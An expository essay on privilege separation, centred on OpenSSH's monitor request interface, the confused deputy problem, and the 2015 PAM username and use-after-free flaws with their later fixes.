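# The trusted component's request interface as the remaining attack surface in privilege separation

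## Privilege separation, the request interface and the confused deputy

Privilege separation divides a program so that an intruder who breaks into one part cannot do everything the program can do. One part, the worker, handles untrusted input and has no special rights. The other part, the monitor, is small and trusted. It holds the rights and performs privileged operations when the worker requests them. The remote-login server OpenSSH is the standard example. The same design is used in web browsers and, more recently, in AI agents in which a language model generates "tool calls" that other software carries out.

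After the split, the monitor still holds the rights and can use them on the worker's behalf when it receives a request. An intruder who takes over the worker can send any of these requests. The request interface consists of every message the monitor accepts, along with its arguments, the order in which it may arrive, and the reply. If a request allows too much, or the monitor checks it against the wrong thing, the intruder can use it to do what the split was meant to prevent.

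### Processes, users and messages

A process is a running program and the memory it uses. The kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps processes apart with help from the hardware. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a simple version of this mechanism. A processor register holds the lowest memory address the current program may use and the number of locations beyond it, and the hardware checks every memory reference against those two numbers. Another bit records whether the supervisor, the forerunner of today's kernel, is running. The register can change only while that bit is on, and a user program can turn the bit on only through an instruction that hands control to the supervisor at a planned entry point. Current machines use page tables instead of two numbers, but a program still has to make a request to the kernel, known as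 a system call, to reach anything outside its own memory.

Rights on Unix-like systems belong to users. Each process runs under a numeric user ID, and each file has an owner, a group and a set of permissions. Heiser's lecture slides *Object Capabilities* (2026) give the test the kernel applies: a process may read, write or execute a file if its user ID is 0, or if it runs as the owner and the owner has that permission, or if it belongs to the group and the group has it, or if everybody has it. User ID 0 is the superuser, "root", so root passes the test whatever the file's permissions are. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003), which describes OpenSSH's split, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman object that the kernel mainly distinguishes the superuser from everyone else. A server that needs root for one small job, such as reading the password file, therefore has root for all its jobs, including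 parsing whatever arrives from the network.

Two processes that cannot access each other's memory need another way to cooperate. They usually use inter-process communication (IPC), which can be a pipe or socket that one process writes to and the other reads from, or a region of memory that they share.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder's paper is still the usual source for the principles behind privilege separation. Two of the eight it lists matter here. One is least privilege, which means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs to audit when misuse is suspected.

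Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder conclude that the system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. They also conclude that designers should be skeptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

Designers can use least privilege to decide where to split a program and complete mediation to decide what must happen at the boundary. The splitting has received far more attention. Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues (2022) observe in *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* that almost all modern frameworks for splitting programs neglect the security of the interfaces they create.

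### Why split a program at all

Large programs have bugs, and some let an outsider run arbitrary code. *Privilege separation in OpenSSH*, a set of MIT lecture notes from 2026, describes two responses. Plan A is to find and fix the bugs and avoid making new ones, which has made much progress but is still not enough for large systems. Plan B is to design the system to stay secure despite its bugs. Splitting a program into parts is a form of plan B, because it limits what a successful attack can reach and separates the attacker from the code that would do the most harm if it failed.

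A designer can divide a system by service, by user, by how buggy the code looks, by how directly it faces attackers, or by which operations inherently need privilege. No single choice is right for every system, but the procedure afterwards is always the one Provos and colleagues describe. The worker, which they call the slave, sends a request to the monitor. The monitor validates the request and, if it is permissible at that moment, carries it out and returns the result.

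Researchers now treat privilege separation as a form of compartmentalization, which is any division of one program into parts with different permissions. In *SoK*, Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2024) review 211 research efforts and 61 mainstream systems, and identify validating everything that crosses a boundary between parts as a key problem in the field.

### Assume the attacker owns the worker

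Researchers in this field generally assume that the attacker controls the worker completely. Provos and colleagues grant the adversary full control of the process and any system call it can make. Hu, Sun and Olivier (2026), in *Compartmentalization-Aware Automated Program Repair*, likewise assume an attacker who can run arbitrary code inside the compromised part. The assumption is pessimistic but fair, since the designer chose to expose the worker.

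Once we assume that an attacker controls the worker, nothing in the worker's own code counts as a safeguard. The original worker may always check a file name before passing it on, or never request a payment before asking for a password, but the attacker can skip these steps. The attacker can send any message the monitor will parse, with any arguments, in any order, as often as they like. Lefeuvre and colleagues give a small example of the ordering problem. A component offers two functions, init() and work(), and its code depends on init() having run first, but a hostile caller can start with work(). Before the program was split, its own code made the two calls in the right order. After the split, the component has to enforce that order itself.

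As long as the isolation between processes holds, an attacker who controls the worker cannot read the monitor's memory, alter its code or open files with its rights. The attacker can only make requests that the monitor accepts and learn whatever the replies reveal. According to MIT's notes, the monitor has full root privileges, but the operations it exports are much less damaging than root access.

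Some of the attacker's remaining power comes from ordinary bugs. A malformed message may trigger a programming error in the code that parses it, which is why Provos and colleagues call for a careful audit of the interface. But a well-formed request that the monitor executes exactly as its programmer intended can do just as much harm, and a test that looks for crashes will miss it because nothing crashes.

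### The kernel is a separate surface

The worker also makes system calls to the kernel, which has more power than any monitor. An attacker who finds an exploitable kernel bug through these calls can become root and bypass the monitor. Provos and colleagues exclude this attack by assuming that the system-call interface is secure. That assumption was optimistic. Lefeuvre and colleagues note that people still regularly report vulnerabilities in Linux's system-call interface after decades of hardening.

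The usual remedy is to let the worker make fewer kinds of system call. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* page notes that the kernel exposes a large number of calls to every process, many of which the process never uses. Seccomp lets a process install a filter that restricts which calls it can make. Chromium's *Linux Sandboxing* guide describes two layers of sandboxing. The first keeps a process away from most resources, and the second, which uses seccomp, shrinks the part of the kernel the process can attack.

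A seccomp filter does not protect the monitor from harmful requests sent by a worker that is allowed to contact it. The filter cannot follow pointers, as the Linux kernel documentation explains, so it can detect that the worker is writing to a socket but cannot inspect the message. The kernel and the monitor's request interface therefore need separate defenses.

### Hardy's compiler

The classic account of a trusted program doing harm on request, Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), is older than any of these systems. Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

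Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Customers ran it by typing RUN (SYSX)FORT and could also name a file to receive debugging output. The staff had modified the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used. It wrote these to (SYSX)STAT, a file name fixed inside the compiler. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", the right to write files in its own directory. That directory also held the billing records, (SYSX)BILL. A user learned that name and supplied it as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. Because the compiler had the license, the operating system granted the request, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

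The compiler held authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the license from Tymshare. The license was meant for statistics and the customer's authority for debugging output, but the compiler could not indicate to the operating system which one a request relied on. Heiser's slides use the term ambient authority for such rights, which apply to whatever a process does without the process having to specify them.

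Hardy considers the obvious repairs, and none of them is good. The compiler could refuse names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote that code, and some people had legitimate access to it. It could refuse (SYSX)BILL, but then someone would have to change the compiler for every new sensitive file. Limiting the compiler's license to the statistics file would have protected the billing file, but a customer could still have named (SYSX)STAT and ruined the statistics, so least privilege alone does not solve the problem. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. This worked for the compiler, but other applications needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the rule for when a program could open a file, it had fourteen "ands"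 and "ors".

### What a capability changes

Hardy's solution is the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use the object it names. Here, each capability both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The compiler starts with a capability for the statistics file, and the customer gives it another for the debugging output. The compiler writes each kind of output through the matching capability and never handles a file name. A customer with no right to write to the billing file has no capability for it, and so cannot give one to the compiler.

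Unix has something close to this in the file descriptor, a handle to an open file that one process can pass to another. What Linux calls "capabilities" are different. They are units of root's power that are attached to a process. Heiser points out that a compiler with such units still uses ambient authority and is just as easy to confuse.

How much real capabilities solve depends on what counts as confusion. Gallo's *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives four conditions, where (o, r) is the right to perform operation o on resource r: a user U lacks (o, r), a deputy D has it, U sends D a request, and D performs o on r as a consequence. In Hardy's story, o is writing and r is (SYSX)BILL. Taken literally, the conditions also fit the compiler's writing of (SYSX)STAT, which Tymshare wanted even though the customer had no right to write that file. They also fit every working monitor, since a monitor's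 job is to do what the worker may not. Gallo's model can exclude these cases because a user's rights can include operations the user is entitled to cause as well as those the user performs directly. But then somebody has to write down what each requester is entitled to cause, and the monitor has to identify the requester.

Gallo holds that the classic confused deputy cannot occur when the requester presents a capability with the request. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, define the attack differently and prove that capabilities do not always prevent it. They consider a program free of such attacks if, for every location the attacker wants to change, either the attacker's code makes no difference to the final value or the attacker could have written that value there directly. Capabilities protect a compiler that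 receives its output file from the caller, but not a privileged program that copies a value from a place the attacker can write to into one the attacker cannot. That program legitimately holds the right to write there, and the attacker chooses only what it writes. They compare this to SQL injection, in which text from a web form runs as a database command. A capability determines only which object a request may touch, so the monitor still has to check the rest of the request.

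### Three ways a request interface fails

The failures in documented systems fall roughly into three kinds.

A request can be broader than its purpose. Suppose a weather program's worker only needs to save one settings file, but its monitor offers a request that writes any file at any path. An attacker who controls the worker can then use that request to write other files without having to deceive the monitor.

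A monitor can become a confused deputy, using its own authority for a requester who lacks that authority because it does not check who it is acting for. For example, a clinic's monitor might use its own database rights to cancel any appointment whose number it receives, without checking whether the requesting patient made that appointment. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes the same fault in an AI agent that fetches salary records for an employee who is not allowed to see them.

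A monitor can also rely on forgeable state, meaning a fact that the worker supplies or can change. The monitor may perform the right check, but the evidence comes from the worker, which may be compromised. For example, a bank's monitor might release an account statement as soon as the worker reports that the customer typed the correct password.

These kinds overlap, and a repair can turn one into another. Suppose the clinic's programmers try to fix their mistake by adding a patient number to the cancellation message, which the monitor compares with the name on the booking. If the patient number comes from the worker, an attacker who controls the worker can send the number that matches. The monitor is then still a confused deputy, and it also relies on forgeable state.

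## The OpenSSH monitor as designed

OpenSSH is a free implementation of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines over an encrypted connection. Before privilege separation, the process that served each connection ran as root from an unauthenticated client's first message until the session ended. It could not easily give up root sooner because, as Provos and colleagues point out, the server needs its private host key again whenever the two sides renew encryption keys, and needs root to open a terminal whenever the client requests one. An exploitable bug anywhere in that process could therefore give an attacker root.

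Provos and colleagues put the decision about what to allow inside the program, in a monitor that checks the user's credentials itself and records the result. A sandbox around the whole server would not have been enough, because it has no record of who has logged in. It would have to allow everything a logged-in user might need, and an attacker who took over the server would get all of that without logging in.

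### One monitor for each connection

A process listens on port 22 and starts a new monitor, running as root, for every connection. The monitor starts a worker, which drops its privileges before it reads anything from the network. The worker changes its root directory to an empty one, so that it cannot reach any real files, and switches to a user ID and group ID that are otherwise unused. It then handles everything the client sends, including parsing, decompression and decryption. The worker sends requests to the monitor and receives replies over a pair of connected sockets.

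Each monitor serves one connection, so it never has to work out which of several clients a request is for. It also guards relatively little. MIT's notes list the server's private key, the password database and the ability to change user ID. OpenSSH is an easy case for privilege separation in this respect.

### Three types of request

Provos and colleagues classify requests by the result the worker needs. An informational request gets an answer. The message starts with a 32-bit length and an 8-bit number for the request type, and most of OpenSSH's privileged operations fit this form. The monitor can also store its answers. In a challenge-response login, for example, the monitor creates the challenge, the worker shows it to the user and sends back the response, and the monitor compares the response with the stored challenge. The worker could easily generate a random challenge itself, but the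 monitor could not then verify that the challenge was fresh.

When the worker makes a capability request, the monitor opens a file that the worker has no right to open and sends the file descriptor over the socket in a special control message. The kernel then adds a matching entry to the worker's list of open files. The worker can use that file but gains no general right to open others.

The third type, change of identity, is the hardest to implement. After a successful login the worker should run as the user, but Unix has no portable way for a process without root to switch to another user. So the worker has to exit, and the monitor starts a replacement that runs as the user.

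### One login through the monitor

*Group selection.* The client and server first agree on a secret key. In one variant of the Diffie-Hellman method, the client can ask for a mathematical group of a certain size, and the server keeps suitable groups in a file the worker cannot open. The worker therefore sends the monitor a minimum, preferred and maximum size, and the monitor returns a group. In the original source code by Provos and Friedl (2002), *monitor.c* checks that the three sizes are in a sensible order even though the worker should already have done so, "in case the child got corrupted". This request matters less now because the developers turned that variant off by default in OpenSSH *release 10.0* (2025).

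The client needs proof that it has reached the right server. The worker computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of all the values the client and server have exchanged. The monitor signs the hash with the server's private key, and the client checks the signature with the matching public key.

*User validation.* Once the connection is encrypted, the client sends a username, which the worker passes to the monitor. The monitor looks up the account, stores the name and reports whether that user may log in. For a valid user, the reply includes details such as the home directory and shell, with an asterisk in place of the password entry. If the name is invalid, the login continues as usual but every attempt fails.

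*Password or key check.* To check a password, the worker sends only the password. The monitor tests it against the account it stored in the previous step, so a compromised worker cannot look up one user and then log in as another. (Another request did carry the username a second time, which led to a flaw that OpenSSH fixed in 2015.)

Logging in with a public key takes two requests. In the first, the worker submits a key, and the monitor stores it if it is acceptable for the account. In the second, the worker forwards the client's signature and the signed data. The monitor checks that the key matches the stored one and that the signed data contains the stored username and this session's identifier, with no trailing data. The identifier is the hash from the first signing request. The worker supplied that hash, but the monitor fixed its value before receiving any username.

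Once the monitor has accepted the login, it collects the worker's state and waits for the worker to exit. The state includes the encryption keys, packet counters, any buffered data and the compression state. The monitor then starts a new worker, which switches to the user's ID and unpacks the state. Unpacking the state in the new worker protects the monitor from corrupted data.

The compression library, zlib, made this step awkward. It builds up a dictionary from everything sent so far, so the server cannot stop compressing and start afresh. The original design kept zlib's data in memory that the worker shared with the monitor. According to MIT's notes, that code was complex and had bugs, and OpenSSH removed it in 2016 by no longer compressing anything before login. The transfer of state remains, and OpenSSH made the checks on it stricter in *release 10.4* (2026).

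*Terminal creation.* The new worker has only the user's rights. To give the user a shell, it needs a pseudo-terminal, the software equivalent of a screen and keyboard. Creating one means opening a device that belongs to root and making the user its owner, so the monitor does this and passes the file descriptor to the worker.

Some old systems cannot pass file descriptors, so Provos and colleagues accepted that privilege separation there would have to end at login. According to the OpenSSH (2026) notes for version 10.6, the process serving the logged-in user kept root on those systems that also require root to create a terminal. That process could perform some actions as root and bypass controls on the user, such as the rule that ordinary users may not listen on low-numbered network ports. The developers disabled two features on these systems and plan to drop support for them.

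### The table of permitted requests

The monitor has a table with one row for each request type, containing the type number, some flags and the function that carries out the request. When a message arrives, the monitor reads the type number and looks for the row. If there is no such row, or the row lacks the flag that marks it as currently permitted, the monitor terminates. Otherwise it runs the function. These are the main rows for the period before login in Provos and Friedl's source code.

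| Request | Flag | When the monitor begins to permit it |
|---|---|---|
| Select a group | once only | at the start |
| Sign a hash with the host key | once only | at the start |
| Look up a user | once only | after a signature |
| Set the requested service | once only | after a user lookup |
| Check a password | decides authentication | after the service is set |
| Ask whether a key is acceptable | part of authentication | after the service is set |
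| Verify a signature by that key | decides authentication | after the service is set |

The functions themselves switch the permissions on. The signing function, for instance, ends by permitting a user lookup. Together the rows form a finite-state machine, which the monitor uses to enforce the order of calls: what the worker may do next depends on what it has already done. Provos and colleagues kept the number of valid requests small at every stage to give an intruder less to attack.

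After a request flagged once-only has run, the monitor no longer permits it. User lookup has a second safeguard, a counter that makes the monitor terminate on any second attempt. An intruder who controls the worker can therefore test only one username per connection.

Only a request whose row is flagged as deciding authentication can complete a login. If the function for any other request reports success, the monitor terminates. After a correct password, the monitor still checks whether the server's settings allow root to log in this way and whether the account was valid.

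After login, the monitor switches to a second table. This table has no password or key checks, because the user has already logged in, but it includes terminal creation. It also includes group selection and signing, now without the once-only flag, because a long session may renew its keys many times.

Terminating on a bad request is harsh but does little harm, because the monitor serves only one connection and a worker that sends a forbidden request is either broken or under an attacker's control. Other users have their own monitors, so they are unaffected.

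The December 2024 version of *monitor.c* that ships with FreeBSD still has the same kind of table and the same flags. The 2002 loop counted failed login attempts but left the limit to code outside the loop. The 2024 version terminates the monitor when failures exceed the configured maximum. A comment beside the check reads "Shouldn't happen", which is true as long as nobody has taken over the worker.

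The February 2026 revision of *monitor.h* (Provos, 2002) defines 25 request types, several of them for version 1 of the SSH protocol. The 2024 file has no table for that version, so a worker that sends one of those old requests only causes the monitor to terminate.

### What a narrow request withholds

To prove the server's identity, the worker asks the monitor to sign with the server's private key, so an intruder who takes over a worker can obtain signatures only until that connection ends. Giving the worker the key would be simpler, but an intruder could then copy it and impersonate the server from anywhere for as long as the key remained in use.

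Passwords follow the same pattern. If the worker could read the password file, an intruder who controlled it could copy every entry and try to crack them elsewhere. Instead, the request checks one password for one account and returns a yes or no. According to MIT's notes, an intruder can use this request to try to log in, but could mostly have done that with an ordinary SSH client. The comparison holds only if the monitor limits guesses, which is why the check in the 2024 version matters.

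After login, the intruder has even less to gain. The worker can reach the user's files, but so can anyone who can log in as that user. Beyond that, the intruder can only create terminals, which does little damage.

### What the signing request still grants

MIT's notes describe one operation as "slightly worrisome". A compromised worker can ask the monitor to sign a hash from another connection, and the attacker could then impersonate the server to the client on that connection. The attacker cannot stockpile signatures, because fresh random values make each new connection's hash unpredictable.

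The request is meant to prove the server's identity on this connection, but it provides a signature on any value of the right length. In 2002 the monitor checked that the value was 20 bytes long, the length of the hash then in use, and signed it. The once-only flag limits an intruder to one signature per connection before login, and the limit no longer applies after login.

In a comment on the signing function in FreeBSD's copy, the developers ask whether the monitor should check these requests more closely, and say this is "not trivial" because the monitor receives only the hash and not the values behind it. To check properly, the monitor would need to receive the exchanged values and compute the hash itself. That would move more code that handles the client's data into the process that runs as root, which privilege separation was meant to avoid.

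The monitor checks a newer use of the same request more strictly. A server can prove to a client that it also holds other host keys, so that the client can learn them before the server switches to them. The monitor has the session identifier and the key, so it can build the expected message itself. It compares this message with the worker's version and terminates if the two differ. OpenSSH *release 10.5* (2026) also limited each key to one signature when the server answers a request for these proofs.

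An intruder who controls the worker can do some harm without sending the monitor any requests. The worker can still open network connections, so the intruder could send spam from the server or attack machines that trust its address. The intruder could also try to exhaust the machine's memory or processor time. Provos and colleagues suggest resource limits and an external sandbox to address these problems.

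### What the split cost

Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 existing lines, or 2%. Many of the changes only wrap a function call. For example, where the old code called the password-checking function, the new code calls a stand-in that takes the same arguments, sends a request to the monitor and waits for the answer. The monitor and the code for packing data into messages added about 3,000 lines.

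OpenSSH's designers also considered using two workers. The first would keep running after login and handle the encryption, while the second ran the user's shell. No state would have to move between processes, and an attacker who exploited the encryption code would not get the user's rights. But a logged-in user can usually run any command, so the gain is small except where the server restricts which commands a user may run. Every login would also need a third process, and all the data would pass through an extra step.

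The design did not measurably slow OpenSSH. On a 1.13 GHz Pentium III laptop, an uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds with privilege separation and 0.767 without it. An uncompressed transfer of a 10-megabyte file took 1.994 seconds with it and 1.989 without. These differences, and those in the two tests with compression, are smaller than the variation the paper reports between measurements. The monitor takes part in logins and key renewals but never handles the bulk of the data.

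### Does one third of the code mean one third of the risk?

Provos and colleagues count 25,980 lines of code, including code from outside libraries. Of these, 8,391 lines, or 32.3%, still run with privilege. They reason that if errors are spread fairly evenly over the lines, about two thirds of future errors will not give an attacker extra privileges. This is a rough estimate, which they call a back-of-the-envelope analysis.

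Only 900 of the privileged lines belong to the monitor itself. More than half of the rest come from the part of the OpenSSL library that handles large-number arithmetic, hashing and public-key cryptography. This code is privileged because the monitor uses it, but an intruder can reach it only through the few requests that call it. An error there may be much harder to exploit than one in the code that parses network packets, which any stranger can reach. For errors like these, the assumption that errors are spread evenly through the code probably understates the benefit of privilege separation.

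For code that decides who may log in, by contrast, the line count understates the risk. Authentication accounts for 803 privileged lines, about 3% of the total, but a single wrong answer there lets an attacker in without taking over the worker. *OpenSSH 10.6p2 released* (Hansteen, 2026) describes a recent critical flaw that let attackers bypass the password check on certain Linux systems, including Alpine Linux. The monitor performs that check, so privilege separation offered no protection. The developers traced the root cause to software outside OpenSSH, and the 2003 count excludes the system's C library.

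As further evidence, the paper reviews five flaws in earlier versions of OpenSSH. Three could give root access to an attacker who had not logged in: an integer overflow in packet processing, a memory error in zlib and a bug in challenge-response login. The other two, in the code for channels and for Kerberos tickets, could give root access to a logged-in user. Provos and colleagues conclude that privilege separation would have contained all five. An attacker using one of the first three would have controlled only an unprivileged worker, and a user exploiting either of the others would have controlled only a process with rights that user already had.

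This is better evidence than the line count because it concerns real flaws, some of them unknown when the developers built the split. The zlib flaw is especially persuasive because no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found it. But five flaws is a small sample. If errors were spread evenly over the lines, all five would fall in the unprivileged two thirds by chance about one time in seven.

The test also could not reveal flaws in the request interface. All five flaws were in code that existed before the split, when there was no monitor and no requests to misuse. They show that the worker is a good place to contain bugs, but they don't show whether the monitor's own checks are correct.

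### The warning to audit the interface

Provos and colleagues warn that an adversary who has compromised the worker could use the request interface to attack the monitor, so they call for a careful audit. They do not claim that the interface is safe by construction, but they cite three points in its favor: the monitor strictly checks every request, there are few valid requests, and any invalid request causes termination.

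That audit continues, and AI systems now do part of the work. OpenSSH's 2026 release notes describe a large number of security bug reports, many of them for bugs found by AI models or with their help. They also mention cases in which a second researcher independently found a bug that an AI tool had already identified. A researcher at Anthropic suggested one change in version 10.5: the server now checks whether it allows a type of key before parsing the key, which exposes less of the parsing code before login.

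The monitor's replies need auditing as well as the worker's requests. When the monitor answers a user lookup, it also sends the worker a copy of the server's settings. According to a comment in the 2024 file, this copy "leaks raw pointers", which are addresses in the monitor's memory. These addresses give the worker no rights, but they could help an intruder exploit a memory error in the monitor. In version 10.4, the developers reworked the code that manages these settings to pass them between the separated processes more exactly.

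## The OpenSSH flaw of 2015: a username sent twice

In August 2015 Moritz Jodeit, a researcher at Blue Frost Security, reported two flaws in the requests that OpenSSH's monitor accepts. The more serious one let an intruder who had taken over a worker, and who also had an ordinary account on the machine, log in as someone else, including root. The company's *BFS-SA-2015-002* (2015) describes both flaws, which are listed in the public CVE catalogue as CVE-2015-6563 and CVE-2015-6564.

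Provos and colleagues had tested their design against five older flaws, all in code that predated privilege separation. The two flaws Jodeit reported were in the request interface itself.

### PAM adds six requests

Both flaws involve Pluggable Authentication Modules (PAM), a library that lets an administrator choose how a Unix-like system checks its users. A program that uses PAM starts a transaction for a named user, and the modules in the administrator's configuration, rather than the program, do the checking. One module might compare a password with the local password file, while another queries a company's central directory or requests a code from the user's phone.

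The flaws affected only the portable version of OpenSSH, which runs on systems other than OpenBSD. There the monitor calls PAM, but the prompts and the user's answers have to pass through the worker, which handles the connection to the client. An ordinary password check needs one request. PAM support adds six more requests to the monitor's table. They open a transaction, check the account, set up an exchange of prompts and answers, fetch a prompt, deliver an answer and close the exchange.

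### One name for the password, another for the login

Before any of these requests, the worker sent the monitor the username to look up. The monitor stored the name and the account record, which is the password database entry that holds the user ID, home directory and shell. The two matched at that point because the monitor had used the name to find the record.

The request that set up the PAM exchange then included the username again. The monitor replaced its stored name with the one in the message but did not update the account record. A compromised worker could send a different name the second time, but a normal worker always sent the same one, so ordinary use would not have revealed the fault.

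From then on, PAM used only the stored name, while the login used only the account record. If the stored name was a student's and the account record was root's, the student's own password opened a session as root.

The monitor looked up a real account and PAM verified a real password, but nothing ensured that the two belonged to the same person. The unprivileged process could therefore forge the username, just as a renderer can forge a web origin if Chromium's browser process accepts it without checking.

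The table of permitted requests did not prevent the flaw. The monitor uses a flag and a counter to allow only one user lookup per connection, but those limits apply to one type of request, and another type wrote to the same variable. To protect the stored name, the developers needed to control all the code that could change it.

### What an attacker needed

The attacker needed control of the worker before login, which normally requires a separate exploitable bug. They also needed a valid account, even one with very limited rights, and a server running portable OpenSSH 6.9p1 or earlier with PAM turned on.

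MITRE, which assigned the CVE numbers, read the first condition more broadly in its *CVE request* (2015). An attacker might have the worker's user ID for a reason unrelated to OpenSSH's code, such as an administrator's mistake. If a bug in the worker had let the attacker in, that bug would get a separate CVE number. MITRE thus treated a weakness in the monitor as a vulnerability in its own right, even though nobody could reach it with an ordinary SSH client.

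That seems right, because the monitor exists for the case in which the worker has already been compromised. The flaw would not have helped an intruder without an account. On a university server with thousands of account holders, however, it would have undone much of what privilege separation achieved, because any of them who found a bug in the packet-handling code could have gone on to become root.

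The advisory does not give the flaw's age, and it wrongly states that privilege separation "was introduced with version 5.9". Provos and Friedl's *monitor.c* dates from 2002 and the paper on the design from 2003, years before that version.

### A fix that deleted three lines

Jodeit reported the flaws on 10 August 2015, and OpenSSH released version 7.0 with both fixes the next day. The fix for the username flaw, which the OpenSSH developer Miller (2015) recorded in *Don't resend username to PAM; it already has it*, only deletes three lines, two from *monitor.c* and one from the file that holds the worker's side of the requests. openSUSE's version of the patch for an older release, *openssh-6.6p1-pam_privsep_dont_resend_username.patch*, shows that one of the monitor's two lines printed a debugging message and the other overwrote the stored username.

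Miller removed the argument, so the worker could no longer send a second name. Making the monitor compare the argument with the stored name would also have closed the hole, but the monitor would still have been parsing a value it did not need, and a later programmer could have weakened the comparison.

### The order of requests is also an input

CVE-2015-6564 was a use-after-free, a bug in which a program uses memory it has already freed. The monitor keeps a small record of a PAM exchange while it is in progress, and frees that memory when the worker sends a request to close the exchange. In the flawed versions, the monitor still accepted other PAM requests afterwards, and the code handling them used the record even though its memory might by then hold something else.

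Every message could be well formed and have valid arguments. The fault appeared only when the messages arrived in an order that the normal worker never used. A hostile caller could keep using a component after shutting it down, whereas the caller in Lefeuvre and colleagues' example used a component before setting it up.

The developers had flagged the closing request as once-only, which stopped a worker from making the monitor free the same memory twice. But the flag did not disable the other five requests.

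Jodeit considered whether an attacker could use the flaw to log in without a password, but found no way to do "anything interesting" with it. The freed record contained no pointers or lengths, which would have been the most useful things to corrupt. Another flag was also an obstacle, because among the PAM requests only the closing one can decide authentication, and the monitor accepts it only once. Blue Frost Security concluded that this combination most probably prevented the attack, but acknowledged that someone more creative might find a use for the flaw.

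So the table limited the damage, although nobody had designed those flags with this bug in mind. OpenSSH 7.0 fixed the use-after-free. A year later, a change logged by Miller (2016), in *branch master updated (dc664d1 -> b38b95f)*, tightened the monitor's state machine for PAM calls, the part that determines which of these requests the monitor permits at each stage.

### Later changes to the boundary

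OpenSSH also removed the shared memory for zlib's data in 2016. The data itself had posed only a modest risk. MIT's notes explain that the monitor passed the memory on without looking inside, so a corrupted pointer could only cause errors in the new worker, which had the rights of a user who had already logged in. The code that managed the memory was a bigger worry because it contained operations whose result the C language does not define. The developers also had cryptographic reasons to stop compressing data before login.

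The developers later began to divide the server into separate programs. They first moved the handling of each connection out of the process that listens for new ones. According to release notes that FreeBSD distributed, the listener could then be much smaller because it no longer had to support the SSH protocol. The same change removed the remaining support for running OpenSSH without privilege separation.

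Version 10.0, released in April 2025, moved the code for the authentication phase into a separate program, sshd-auth. The main reason, according to OpenSSH (2025), was to give it an "entirely disjoint address space" from the code for the rest of the connection. Previously the worker began as a copy of the process that became its monitor, so an intruder in the worker could learn a good deal about the monitor's memory layout. A separate program has its own layout, which should make memory errors such as CVE-2015-6564 harder to exploit. The change would not have helped against the username flaw, which an attacker could use without knowing any memory addresses.

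In OpenSSH 10.5, released in August 2026, the developers moved the check on a public key's type ahead of the code that parses the key (Miller, 2026, *OpenSSH 10.5 released*). Until version 10.3, released in April 2026, the check was too loose, and an administrator who allowed one ECDSA algorithm in effect allowed all of them.

The recent flaw most similar to the username flaw was in the code for GSSAPI, an interface that OpenSSH can use for Kerberos logins. The notes for version 10.6, from October 2026, describe two repairs (OpenSSH, 2026). The server now resets its GSSAPI state before each login attempt, and it stores a user's GSSAPI credentials only if the attempt succeeds. Previously, credentials from a failed attempt could remain and become available after a different attempt succeeded. This could happen without a compromised worker, but as with the username flaw, the server had combined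 information from two steps that did not belong together.

The newest release, 10.6p2, came out on 5 November 2026 and contains the workaround for the password bypass on Alpine Linux and similar systems. It entered Debian's backports on 3 December, according to *Accepted openssh 1:10.6p2-1~bpo13+1 (amd64 source) into stable-backports* (2026). Systems that use PAM for passwords were not affected. The developers released the workaround the day after they learned of the flaw. Hansteen quotes their explanation that AI agents now sometimes rediscover a bug within hours, so keeping a known flaw secret for long mainly benefits attackers.

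### When PAM itself changes the name

The 2015 fix stopped the worker from changing the username during a PAM login, but a PAM module can also replace the username, which PAM keeps as part of the transaction. For years OpenSSH ignored such changes, so if a module replaced Alice's name with Bob's and then accepted Bob's password, the server could still log the user in as Alice. This is the same mismatch as in 2015, but here an administrator's configuration causes it.

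Marco Trevisan proposed a check in *auth-pam*, a 2025 message to the openssh-unix-dev mailing list. After the PAM modules had run, the server would compare PAM's username with the one it had stored and refuse the login unless they matched exactly.

Dmitry Levin, writing as ldv in the *auth-pam* thread, objected that some modules change the name for good reasons. For example, the pam_canonicalize_user module in Linux's version of PAM looks up the name in the password database and replaces it with the spelling found there. Levin thought a blanket ban on changes "would be too restrictive".

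Trevisan replied on the openssh-unix-dev mailing list that PAM doesn't ensure that the new name is connected to the old one, so everything depends on the modules being right. Programs such as su and sudo, which run commands as another user, could accept the new name and make sure that this user gets access. Trevisan considered that too risky in OpenSSH, given how it implements PAM. The monitor's design partly supports this view, because by the time the modules run, the monitor has already looked up an account and told the worker about it, and it would have to repeat that work for the new name.

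OpenSSH adopted a check in version 10.1, released in October 2025. According to the release notes (OpenSSH, 2025), sshd, the server program, does not support PAM modules changing the username, and without the check sshd could use a different name from the one PAM had authorised.

The check soon locked out legitimate users. Tikhonov (2025), in *Password authentication fails*, reported that automated tests had begun to fail on the development version of the Linux distribution Fedora shortly after it moved to OpenSSH 10.2. The tests were for SSSD, a service that lets Linux machines use accounts from a central directory. The log shows "authentication success" for a user named TESTUSER, then a failed password for the same user on the next line. OpenSSH had rejected the login even though the password was correct.

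Central directories often accept several forms of one name. They may ignore capitalisation, or let an employee type "user1" when the full account name also includes the company's domain. Converting such names to a standard form is called normalising. An exact comparison cannot distinguish a name changed by normalising from a switch to another person's account.

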